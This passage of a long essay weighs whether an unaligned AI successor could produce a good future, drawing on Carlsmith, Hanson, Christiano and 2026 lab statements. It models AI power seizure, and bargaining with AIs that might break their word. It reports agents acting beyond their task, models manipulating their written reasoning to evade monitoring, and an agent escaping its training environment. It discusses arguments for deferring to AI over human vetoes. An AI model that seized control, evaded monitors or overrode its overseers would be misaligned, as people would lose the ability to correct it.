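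Another commenter thought that selfish wants would run out once everyone was very rich, and that moral aims would then take most of the resources, since there is no limit to how many good lives someone might want to create. Barnett replied that we are much richer than our ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of our income. He is right about income so far, but nobody has yet been as rich as the commenter imagined. In a separate LessWrong thread, a commenter guessed that more than half of the computing power in other galaxies would go to aims people reached by careful reflection, because people who don't reflect rarely want galaxies.

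Altruists with only 3.1 percent of the resources would have to produce 31 times as much value per unit as everyone else to supply most of the value, while altruists with half would need no advantage. Which of these guesses is right affects the worth of a human-run future as much as any argument about AI does.

### Trade with distant civilizations

The LessWrong commenter also estimated the value of control by a misaligned AI, and attributed about half of it to trade with distant civilizations and half to the value of the AI's own activities.

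Such trade would be a form of ECL, in which distant civilizations cooperate without contact. Suppose the paperclip maker wants iron and has little use for starlight once it has finished manufacturing. A distant civilization of joyful digital minds wants energy and has iron to spare. The paperclip maker might then use some of its starlight to run joyful minds, while the distant civilization makes some paperclips. The minds the paperclip maker runs would be good whatever its reasons for running them.

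Setting trade aside, the commenter guessed that a future run by humanity would be worth two thirds as much as one run by the commenter alone, and that a future run by AI would be worth about a ninth as much, or about a sixth of humanity's. The commenter had very little confidence in these numbers. They also thought a misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than no successor from Earth, since aliens might use the space instead, but considerably better than leaving the space unused forever.

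Someone else in the thread thought that control by a misaligned AI was probably worse than nothing, because the AI might threaten or manipulate distant minds instead of trading with them, in competition with better civilizations. The first commenter doubted that civilizations would lose more than 5 percent of their resources to extortion, and put the gains from trade at perhaps 10 percent of the universe's value. Neither figure rests on any evidence, and whether the total is positive or negative depends on which is larger.

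An AI that was indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of workers that felt pain, if that was the most efficient way to make them useful. A commenter on Christiano's essay who puts great weight on preventing suffering noted that pain seems to be a simple way of steering behavior, since it evolved in so many animals. If workers can learn without pain, the danger is much smaller.

### An expected value

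The four invented successors can stand in for what an unaligned AI might turn out to be. The values below are shares of the best possible future. The paperclip maker's 0.001 and the strange society's 0.1 come from the earlier calculation of welfare. The unfeeling explorer gets 0, since only welfare counts here. The reflective moralist gets 0.8, assuming it usually discovers and does what is best. The credences are also invented.

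| Successor | Credence | Value of its future | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Strange society | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Unfeeling explorer | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflective moralist | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1 | | about 0.10 |

The least likely case contributes four fifths of the total, and the most likely one adds almost nothing. If a human-run future achieved half of what is possible, the total would be a fifth of that future's value. This is close to Christiano's 25 percent and about the same as the illustrative 0.2 for leaving space to others. The agreement means little, because different credences give very different totals.

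| Paperclip maker | Strange society | Unfeeling explorer | Reflective moralist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 59% | 20% | 20% | 1% | 0.03 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.26 |

Cutting the moralist's chance from 10 percent to 1 percent removes more than two thirds of the value, while making the strange society two and a half times as likely adds less than a third. People who disagree about the worth of unaligned AI may therefore disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to work out what is good and care about it.

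The totals also depend on the value assigned to each future. If the paperclip maker's workers suffered enough to make its future worth −0.2, the first row's total would fall to zero. If it instead spent 5 percent of its resources on good lives because of distant trade, the total would rise to about 0.125. Someone who valued discovery without conscious experience, and gave the explorer 0.3, would get a total of 0.16.

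The credences should also depend on how the AI comes to power. As the LessWrong commenter observed, if an AI seizes control, its makers failed to give it values that rule this out. Suppose that, given the chance, the paperclip maker would seize power 90 percent of the time, the AIs behind the strange society and the explorer 50 percent each, and the moralist 10 percent. After a seizure, the moralist's credence falls from 10 percent to 1.5, the paperclip maker's rises from 50 to 68, and the expected value drops from 0.10 to about 0.03. An average over all unaligned AIs therefore overestimates the expected value of those that take over by force.

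Given these figures, effort that falls short of controlling AI may still be useful. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* argues that people might be able to give AIs better values even if they can't make them obey, and that some good traits may be about as easy to train as obedience. Bentham's Bulldog draws a similar distinction in the essay Forethought published. Someone can oppose every handover and still hope that, if one happens, it goes to a reflective AI.

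Moving five percentage points of credence from the paperclip maker to the moralist would raise the expected value of an uncontrolled AI from 0.10 to 0.14. With a 10 percent chance of losing control, that shift would be worth 0.004 of the best possible future, which is a lot for a civilization with galaxies to use. But training an AI to act on its own moral judgment might also make it harder to control. If a human-run future is worth half of the best, raising the chance of losing control from 10 percent to just over 11 percent would cancel the gain.

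## Whether values that nobody chose can be trusted

Evolution and history produced human values without anyone choosing them, and most people rely on them anyway. An unaligned AI's values would also come from a process that nobody managed to steer, yet many people who trust evolution and history would never trust that process. Carlsmith examined this difference in a 2024 essay series and traced much of the fear of AI to a wider distrust he calls deep atheism.

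### The bear and the chess engine

Timothy Treadwell loved wild grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska until one ate him. Werner Herzog, who told his story in the film *Grizzly Man*, thought Treadwell had not taken seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". The bear could eat Treadwell without any hostility toward him, and his gentleness did not prevent it.

Deep atheists, like other atheists, deny that a good God made the world, but they also ask what else people trust without evidence. If a perfect being had made everything, whatever exists would exist for some good reason, even if we couldn't see it. Without such a being, nature produces parasitic wasps as readily as flowers, so the fact that something arose naturally is no reason to think it is good.

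Carlsmith compares values that nobody chose to the result of shaking a box of sand. Shaking will almost never produce anything good if only a sandcastle counts, but it will nearly always succeed if anything without suffering counts. So distrust of such values is strongest in people whose own values are hard to satisfy. It is only a starting point, and evidence can quickly overturn it. For example, most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but seeing a car in the driveway is enough to believe it is there.

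Deep atheists also distrust intelligence alone. They think reasoning never supplies a new final value, just as it would not reform Street's coherent Caligula. In a lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith said that a chess engine does not decide to help the poor once it becomes good enough at chess. A mind that cared only about paperclips could also do something like moral philosophy, but it would be working out which bent pieces of wire count as paperclips.

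Moral realists could reply that an intelligent enough paperclip maker would discover moral truths, but few are willing to rely on that. Many say instead that an AI might know what is good and not care, just as people sometimes accept that they should give more to charity but don't do so. This is more plausible than the first reply, but hardly more reassuring than anti-realism.

Nobody could call the bear's indifference bad unless something were trustworthy, and for Yudkowsky that is the human heart. Nature gave us feelings that respond to things in our surroundings, such as friendship and play, so it is no coincidence that we find good things nearby. But nobody chose human values, and they turned out well, at least in the judgment of those who hold them. So being chosen cannot be what makes values trustworthy. When nobody has chosen a set of values, people only lose one reason to expect them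 to be good, and have to look for others.

### From distrust to control

Letting something take its course means relying on whatever else determines the result. Someone who trusts neither nature nor other minds will therefore want to steer events herself.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander uses the name of an ancient god for competition that nobody coordinates. Those who give up other values for power are more likely to win, so over time the winners may be those who gave up the most. Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener" over the whole universe who optimizes for human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that saving humanity would take something about as drastic as using an AI to burn all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on, though he doesn't actually advocate this.

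One can usually argue that people who want power for good ends should leave it to somebody wiser. Carlsmith notes that this argument weakens if technology could make anyone as wise as Abraham Lincoln. The candidates for power would then differ only in their values, and each would trust their own most. If small differences in values are also ruinous, so that one person's ideal future would be as worthless to another as a universe full of paperclips, everybody would want to control the future themselves.

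He thinks the history of such ambitions should worry us. Stalin is the extreme case, and milder ones include planned economies, perfectly designed cities and attempts to fix one's spouse. Because of that history, people tend to be suspicious of someone who seeks power, and it doesn't help much if that person claims to mean well. The story about AI can hide this lesson by encouraging us to condemn a future AI for wanting all the resources. Yudkowsky also wants to "eat the galaxies", to fill them with beings who look around in wonder, so his complaint against the AI must be about what it would do with the galaxies.

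A defender of control can answer that past planners failed because they were ignorant and corruptible, and that a superintelligent planner might be neither. But the people who would build it and decide whose values it served would still be both. Distrusting everything else also doesn't justify trusting oneself. Someone who thinks the world has a 60 percent chance of going well if she leaves it alone, and a 40 percent chance if she takes it over, should leave it alone.

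The opposite attitude, siding with whatever wins, is no safer. Carlsmith finds it in some enthusiasts for unrestrained technology, above all the philosopher Nick Land. Taken literally, it would include siding with whoever ran the prison camps, if they won. A successor's victory would show that it was strong, but anyone who doubts that nature is good should not treat strength as evidence of goodness.

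### Hanson's charge

Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are showing the same prejudice humans have always shown toward strangers, because they hear that AIs may become very different from us and very capable. He calls this "othering" the AIs, and has written that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for it.

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies that AIs differ from our descendants in either respect. He expects companies to shape AIs to fill roles that humans fill now, and expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people. He also thinks our descendants' values will drift far from ours even without AI, because competition and accident change values more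 than reflection does. If he is right on both counts, only partiality can explain the extra fear. Hanson made a related case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025.

Carlsmith agrees with part of this. He accepts that the fear of AI is a fear of something different that we do not control, and that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones. He is also uneasy about one generation controlling the values of the next, whether the next is human or AI.

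Carlsmith thinks some differences in values justify fear. If Bob, unlike his neighbors, enjoys murder, they are right to keep him away from power. Yudkowsky and others who share his worries do not object to silicon minds as such. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into the economy to the conclusion that they will share our values. An employee can do a job well without sharing any of the employer's goals. And if AIs have most of the physical power, it is unclear who would enforce the laws against them.

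Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to determine our values. The beneficiaries of any change would be glad of it, so Carlsmith thinks it more informative to ask whether the Greeks would be glad. Perhaps Aristotle would have given up his defense of slavery after talking it through, in which case he was lucky by his own standards to have failed. But Hanson believes that reflection had little to do with the change, and that the Greeks would still be horrified. If so, their example is a reason for us to want more influence over the future, since we would be in their position.

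Hanson's charge therefore works better as a test of consistency than as reassurance. Anyone who fears drift in AI values should explain why drift in human values is less worrying, but finding that human drift is also dangerous would not make AI drift safe. It is also possible to influence later values without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral scruples, has not altered Sally's mind, because Sally never exists.

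In the closing essay of the series, Carlsmith also separates distrust from hostility. A father can love his five-year-old and still not let him manage the family's money, and a hiker can carry bear spray without thinking there is nothing behind a bear's eyes. Carlsmith accepts most of the deep atheist's view of what is reliable, though he is less certain than some that there are no moral truths and wants people to remain able to notice if there are. But he rejects the idea that an unreliable world deserves only coldness. In the same way, people could care about an AI and still refuse to give it control.

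### Getting along without agreeing

People already live alongside others whose values they don't share. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer) attributes this to a mixture of boundaries, liberal norms and niceness. Boundaries cover what belongs to each person, such as their body, home and property. Liberal norms let people pursue very different aims as long as they don't violate each other's boundaries. Niceness is the readiness to give others' wishes some weight for their own sake.

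Under these norms, an AI that kills people or takes their property has broken the rules that make peace possible, so its victims may defend themselves with force. But if an AI obeys every rule, nobody has the right to attack it just for wanting odd things.

Carlsmith tests the second case with his imagined sect of law-abiding people who stack boxes of paperclips in their garages. He supposes that they are cleverer and better organized than everyone else. Their work makes the whole society richer, their numbers grow, and within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. They never cheat or coerce anyone, and everybody knows they never will. The rest of humanity will live safely on estates that are huge by today's standards, while the sect turns nearly all the other matter within reach into paperclips.

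Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares people who opposed it to a country racing another to settle empty land, not to one defending itself from invasion. They could compete, persuade and buy land of their own, but they could not treat the sect as murderers.

So it matters what people are trusting someone to do. They could trust the sect with their lives but not with the galaxies. They might trust a strict utilitarian with the galaxies but not with their lives, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness. A utilitarian with enough power would therefore have a reason to replace them, even though utilitarianism is a human theory.

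| | Trust it to leave people safe? | Trust it with distant galaxies? |
|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding sect | Yes | No |
| Paperclip maker | Only while that yields more paperclips | No |
| Strange society | Depends on how it treats outsiders | Yes, for a judge who values its joys |
| Unfeeling explorer | Unclear, since it might want the materials | Only for a judge who values discovery that nobody experiences |
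| Reflective moralist | Only if its conclusions include rights for existing people | Yes, if it reasons well and acts on its conclusions |

The norms also bear on who should have a say. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate humanity's wishes includes every human, partly for fairness. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would apply to AIs that are moral patients and already share the world with us when the decision is made. If we could exclude them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we could exclude many humans on the same grounds, and eventually everyone except the programmers. He would not extend this tolerance to sadists or to anyone who demanded suffering slaves, and he admits that drawing such lines relies on particular human values.

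He also admits that the norms are not enough for a good future. A civilization could respect all property and pass its laws democratically while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. A society of unfeeling explorers might do this. To prevent it, someone who cares about those things must have enough power to preserve them.

### When one side is much stronger

Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky the view that only hard power or ethics can protect a boundary. Liberal norms, like cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, are useful mostly when the parties are of comparable strength. Free societies also attract talent, which is part of why so many European scientists worked on the American atomic bomb and not on a German one. But an AI that can copy its best researchers has much less need to attract researchers from elsewhere.

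Some people can behave ethically even when nobody has the power to make them. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens, and accepted that someone as nice as Fridman would not slaughter them on his way out. But this thought experiment concerns one kind man's intentions, and humanity's treatment of farmed animals is better evidence of how people behave toward the weak.

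Carlsmith hopes that humans and AIs with different values will be roughly equal in strength for a while, and that people can use that time to offer AIs a fair stake in the future. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 40 percent chance of seizing everything, and would get nothing if it failed. If it values every unit of resources equally, it would do better to accept any guaranteed share above 40 percent. If the value it gets grows only with the square root of its resources, a share above 16 percent is enough, because √0.16 = 0.4. Once its chance of success reaches 90 percent, these thresholds rise to 90 and 81 percent, leaving humans less than 10 percent in the first case and less than 19 percent in the second.

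An early bargain requires little sacrifice, but the AI must still honor it after growing stronger. An AI that valued keeping its word would do so, but the paperclip maker would cheat once nobody could punish it. Liberal norms would still determine what humans may do in their own defense, but such an AI would have no reason of its own to follow them.

The enforcers might be other AIs. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on Hanson argued that people also "other" AIs by assuming that they will all take the same side. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as one group and would gain little by uniting. AIs might likewise divide along other lines, with some siding with humans. Another reader replied that this assumes many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the result for us might look the same as if the AIs had united. This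 reply is persuasive if none of the AIs cares about humans, since rivals can keep each other in check and still divide our property among themselves.

### What "An Alien Mind" adds

Developers now describe their own systems in language close to Carlsmith's. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and researchers then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. He argues that because this process differs so much from the one that produced human minds, nobody can assume that an AI follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a human would.

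Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do what it is told, from value alignment, in which it acts well even when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar. Value alignment is the kind that matters for a successor, because nobody will be giving it instructions. He describes two ways to train for it. Developers can reward behavior that fits a written set of principles, but this may fail in situations that training didn't cover. They can instead build on the decent characters in the human text a model was trained on, but intensive training toward difficult goals can teach the model to reason in ways that still sound decent but justify whatever achieves the goal.

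One of his examples bears on whether norms bind an AI. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people into helping them, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. They had learned one boundary without the general respect for boundaries that would have let them recognize the others. A single incident can't show how common this is, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor.

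A model's values are also becoming harder to check. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Since he helps run one of those labs, his admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic.

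The essay doesn't show that an AI's unchosen values would be bad. "Alien" describes a mind's origin and how hard it is to understand, and the strange society would be alien in both ways. Pachocki measures alignment by human standards and wants humanity to keep control of the future, so he doesn't ask whether a mind with foreign values might use it well.

*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that China should not let Silicon Valley's warnings about AI slow it down. It objects to describing AI systems as "grown" because people choose the data, the optimizer and the measure of success, and can switch the training off. It calls the word a way of shifting responsibility, and adds that people may still be able to control a system nobody can explain. The piece is right about responsibility, but people can choose a process without choosing its result.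 Dog breeders who select for a flat face, for example, also get dogs that have trouble breathing.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, similarly argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, people could get useful work from AIs whose deeper values they would never trust with the future, including work on making later AIs safer. This is a reason to trust an assistant, but a successor would have no one above it to choose which situations it faced, and it would meet many that nobody had tested.

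## Judging a proposed successor under uncertainty

Anyone deciding whether to accept a particular successor must answer all the earlier questions about it together. The table does this for the four invented cases, from the standpoint of one judge. She cares mainly about how well lives go, whoever lives them, and she relies on the values she holds on reflection unless she becomes convinced of moral truths that overrule them.

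| | Paperclip maker | Strange society | Unfeeling explorer | Reflective moralist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard that decides the case | Almost any, apart from the norms of advanced civilizations | The judge's values, if they extend to unfamiliar lives | Whether discovery matters when nobody experiences it | Moral truth if there is any, and otherwise the judge's values |
| Worth of its own life | Some, if it has feelings | High, across billions of members | None on most views | Unknown |
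| Worth of its aims | Almost none | High, because it wants such lives to continue | Low | Possibly the highest of the four |
| Traits present | Curiosity and cooperation, only as means | Love, joy and long projects | Curiosity for its own sake, without joy | Concern for what is right, perhaps little else that is human |
| Compared with aliens | Worse than the joyful aliens whose space it might take | Much like those joyful aliens | Like machines that feel nothing and reach a galaxy first | Like Williams's benevolent aliens, who may overrule human customs |
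| Verdict | Bad | Good, though far below the best | Close to worthless | Perhaps the best, but the hardest to verify |
| What would change the verdict | Huge numbers of happy workers, or dreadful neighbors that it keeps out | Cruelty to outsiders, or better aliens close behind | Signs of feeling, or a judge who values discovery without experience | A bad starting point that reflection only refines |

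The verdicts cover only the future each successor would create, not any wrong it did in taking power. They are also firmer than a verdict on a real AI could be, because each successor's aims are given by definition. A real paperclip maker could give an interviewer the same answers as the moralist, and nobody can yet check whether a machine is conscious or what it ultimately wants.

### Keeping the choice open

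In his 2018 essay on good successors, Christiano argued that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI, even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people can still hand over control later, and they have more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

Suppose a proposed successor has a 70 percent chance of producing a future worth 0.8 of the best possible one and a 30 percent chance of producing a worthless one, while a human-run future is worth 0.5 on the same scale. Handing over control at once is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 from never handing over. But if people wait and find out which kind of successor it is, they can hand over in the good case and keep control in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

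The advantage depends on what happens during the wait. In the table, losing control leads to an AI whose future is worth 0.1, the illustrative figure used earlier for an unaligned AI.

| While people wait | Value of waiting (handing over now is worth 0.56) |
|---|---|
| They find out, act on it and keep control | 0.71 |
| They learn nothing, and then hand over on the original odds | 0.56 |
| They find out, but would hand over to a good successor only half the time | 0.61 |
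| They find out and would act on it, but have a 25% chance of losing control first | 0.56 |
| They would act only half the time and have a 25% chance of losing control | 0.48 |

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would act on what they learned. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it, and most people would probably ignore an AI that urged drastic action for wild animals. The errors that remain after people have taken good advice will also tend to be the ones they are least willing to correct. Bentham's Bulldog therefore opposes a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison assumes that we already know who has better judgment. A beginner can tell from Carlsen's wins that he is the better player, without understanding his moves, but moral judgment has no comparable score.

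People may also lose control of AI while they are still deliberating. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable. According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, refusing to defer to AIs becomes less competitive as they improve, and controlling sufficiently capable ones becomes infeasible.

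People could also keep formal control but lose the ability to use it, as a parliament would if it could still vote but no longer understood its choices. A commenter on the LessWrong post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argued that humans would need to preserve their institutions to ever take power back, but that this probably wouldn't be enough, because institutions atrophy when they no longer do the work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

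Bentham's Bulldog adds that human control can close off choices too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On this view, it isn't obvious that leaving power with humans, who may later hand it to AI, is safer than giving it to an AI that may later hand it back. This is a fair point about the reflective moralist, which might return power for a good reason. But the paperclip maker would never return it, and people who don't know which AI they are dealing with can't count on getting another chance. Waiting is therefore the better choice only while people are learning something and can still act on it. Redwood Research's proposal might give them some of that time. People would defer to AIs on safety research and strategy once the AIs are only slightly more capable than the work requires, provided they aren't scheming, and could do so without letting them decide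 what the distant future is for.

### Splitting the resources

Some of the disagreement might disappear if humans and AIs governed different places. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while reflective AIs use the rest of the universe for whatever matters most morally. Most people care mainly about life on or near Earth and little about distant galaxies, so long as nothing ghastly happens there. If about 10²² stars are within reach, the AIs would lose almost nothing by leaving one to humans.

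Splitting the universe, so that humans keep the solar system and reflective AIs get the galaxies, is a good answer to uncertainty about value. Someone who thinks one happy solar system is nearly as good as a future can get would have almost everything she wanted. Someone who thinks value grows with resources would also get most of what she wanted, provided the AIs used the galaxies well. But the split protects much less against the risk that we are wrong about the AIs. If they turned out to be paperclip makers that kept their word, the person who valued the galaxies would lose nearly everything. If they broke their word, everyone would lose nearly everything.

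Even honest AIs might horrify people. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that most humans would object if the best use of space were to create an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Humans might also treat digital minds cruelly inside their own region, and Bentham's Bulldog is willing to accept serious moral errors there.

The split conflicts with another of the essay's proposals, giving digital minds political rights. The essay cites an estimate by Bostrom of a quadrillion digital minds for every human, which Bentham's Bulldog says not to take literally. If even a small fraction of them voted in the solar system, they could outvote humans and take away their share. Protecting that share would require a rule that no majority could repeal, which is a small case of the lock-in that Bentham's Bulldog wants to avoid.

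Distant galaxies will take a very long time to reach, so people could agree about the solar system now and decide about the galaxies later. This would keep most of the option value, but only if somebody could stop everyone else from launching probes in the meantime.

### Conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that meet six conditions:

- Alignment, meaning strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. They might behave well in important situations where they could misbehave, or researchers might learn to read their motives from their internal workings.
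- Philosophical aptitude, meaning that the AIs want to find the moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds on new evidence. Professional philosophers could judge whether the AIs were better at philosophy than the best humans.
- No lock-in, meaning that the AIs don't want to make their present values permanent without some strong reason to think them correct.
- Coherence, meaning that their preferences are stable over time and change only for good reasons, which Bentham's Bulldog says is not true of current models.
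- Intelligence in proportion to the decisions. AIs slightly smarter than humans might make some important decisions, but most should wait until the AIs are immensely superior.
- Testing on decisions with lower stakes, such as running a company, followed by a period in which humans and AIs make the high-stakes decisions together.

The reflective moralist meets these conditions by definition. The strange society might not, since its definition doesn't require its members to be good at philosophy, although the judge in the table would be glad to see its future. The conditions are for deciding whether to trust a successor before its future can be seen, and a cautious person could reasonably refuse some good candidates to avoid bad ones.

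An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could pass tests of coherence and intelligence without deception, run a company brilliantly, and fake the other qualities being tested. Its good behavior would prove little if it suspected a test or still feared retaliation, so evidence from its internal workings matters most but is the hardest to get. Judging coherence also requires deciding which reasons for changing one's mind are good, a skill people hoped the AI would provide.

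Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion, to stop one company or government from building an AI that serves only its own interests. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10 percent chance of endorsing a particular terrible plan. The chance that all three endorse it is 1 in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they would all make the same mistake because they learned from the same human text.

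If control shifts gradually, there may be no moment when anyone applies the conditions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that there will still be separate decisions, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. That seems likely, but by then refusing may be very disruptive, because so much else will already depend on AIs.

### Common errors

People who argue about succession often make one of the errors below. Each is easier to see with the help of at least one of the invented successors.

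| Error | How it shows | A case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining only appealing aliens | AIs appear as children, heirs or explorers, and none of them is empty of feeling | The unfeeling explorer |
| Imagining only paperclips | "Alien" or "unaligned" serves as another word for worthless | The strange society |
| Counting the mind and forgetting its aims | The argument goes straight from "it may be conscious" to "let it have the galaxies" | A paperclip maker with feelings |
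| Sliding from "some succession could be good" to "the likely one would be" | A thought experiment supports a plan, without any estimate of what training produces | The moralist, which may be a rare result |
| Sliding between AI that does a task and AI that rules | "Handover" covers both a self-driving car and the government of a galaxy | A moralist that drives a taxi |
| Treating the inevitable as good | "Nobody can stop it" takes the place of a reason to want it | A paperclip maker that wins |

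The fourth error has an opposite, which is to conclude that no successor could be good because the likely one would be terrible.

In 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit proposed an explanation for why belief in a good succession spreads. He suggested that people who build a technology they think may end in catastrophe feel a tension, and that a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history relieves it. This is plausible, but people may also enjoy being among the few who know of a terrible danger, so a similar explanation could be used against those who fear AI. The comfort a belief brings is a reason to check the argument for it carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the belief is true.

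### The public dispute of 2026

At the symposium that Vox described, the organizer, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. He did not want to tie "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". His question is conditional, so he is claiming only that some succession could be good, and the strange society supports that claim. But the claim gives no reason to expect that the AIs companies build will be conscious.

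A researcher from a major AI company said over drinks that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on. But a shared origin is not enough to make an AI a good successor, since a paperclip maker trained on the same text would have it too. The article replies to the successionists that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reason for people to resist replacement, but not a reason to think a successor's future worthless, because the members of a strange successor society would be valuable to themselves.

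Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" conceals how many technologists hold views that would lead to human extinction. Some people who want transformed humans to take over hope that ordinary people would live on alongside these posthumans. Torres finds this totally implausible, and asks why posthumans would keep us around if "we're useless and in the way". Torres is right that values continuous with ours wouldn't guarantee anyone's survival, since descendants who shared many of our values might still want our resources. But being useless leads to extinction only if the powerful give the interests of the weak no weight at all, which is true of the paperclip maker but may not be true of posthumans.

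Teslo criticizes "handoverism", which, unlike successionism, holds that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. The essay quotes Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and also asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in.

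Evidence that the AI was wise would resolve the doubt about alignment but not the question of consent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, that few object to denying children the vote, and that nobody thinks cancer treatments need democratic approval from people who know nothing about cancer. But voters can remove their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. A handover that people could neither refuse nor reverse would lack both safeguards, so Teslo's objection would apply even to the reflective moralist.

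Teslo also quotes someone at an AI lab who does not prefer AI rule but cannot see an alternative once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the industry's "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told a lecture audience that people hold it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. If he is right, much of the apparent support for handing power to AI is only a prediction that it will happen, and the people who predict it may still welcome a way to prevent it.

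Dario Amodei's dispute with his critics is partly about the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In his post of November 25, he said that the reporting had confused the two. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for talking about human control while building much the same products.

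AFP's article in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), reports the denial alongside the Anthropic chief's earlier remarks. One was a 2024 prediction that AIs would be "the leaders" and would give orders to people and to other AIs. In the fuller version that Mills gives, he was talking about research, where AIs might direct people as professors now direct graduate students. That is far from governing a country, but in a February interview he also said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. Control over enough such cases could give AI a great deal of power.

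Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. They may both be right, since a company can sincerely reject handover as a goal and still be building toward it. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *types of handoff to ais*, cautions that depending on others' work isn't the same as trusting them with everything, since a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but incentives stop them. This is reassuring about AI only if similar incentives would restrain it.

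Five days after Amodei's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future. They also proposed that labs agree to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that even perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

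Altman and Brockman's position is close to Christiano's argument for keeping the choice open, but stricter in one respect. Christiano would let people eventually hand over control if they found a good successor, whereas a commitment never to surrender control would exclude even the reflective moralist. Such a commitment is not evidence that the moralist's future would be bad.

The proposal's weakness is practical. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from its training environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". One lab can accept that disadvantage for a while, but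 its restraint does little to keep the choice open if a less careful rival reaches superintelligence first.
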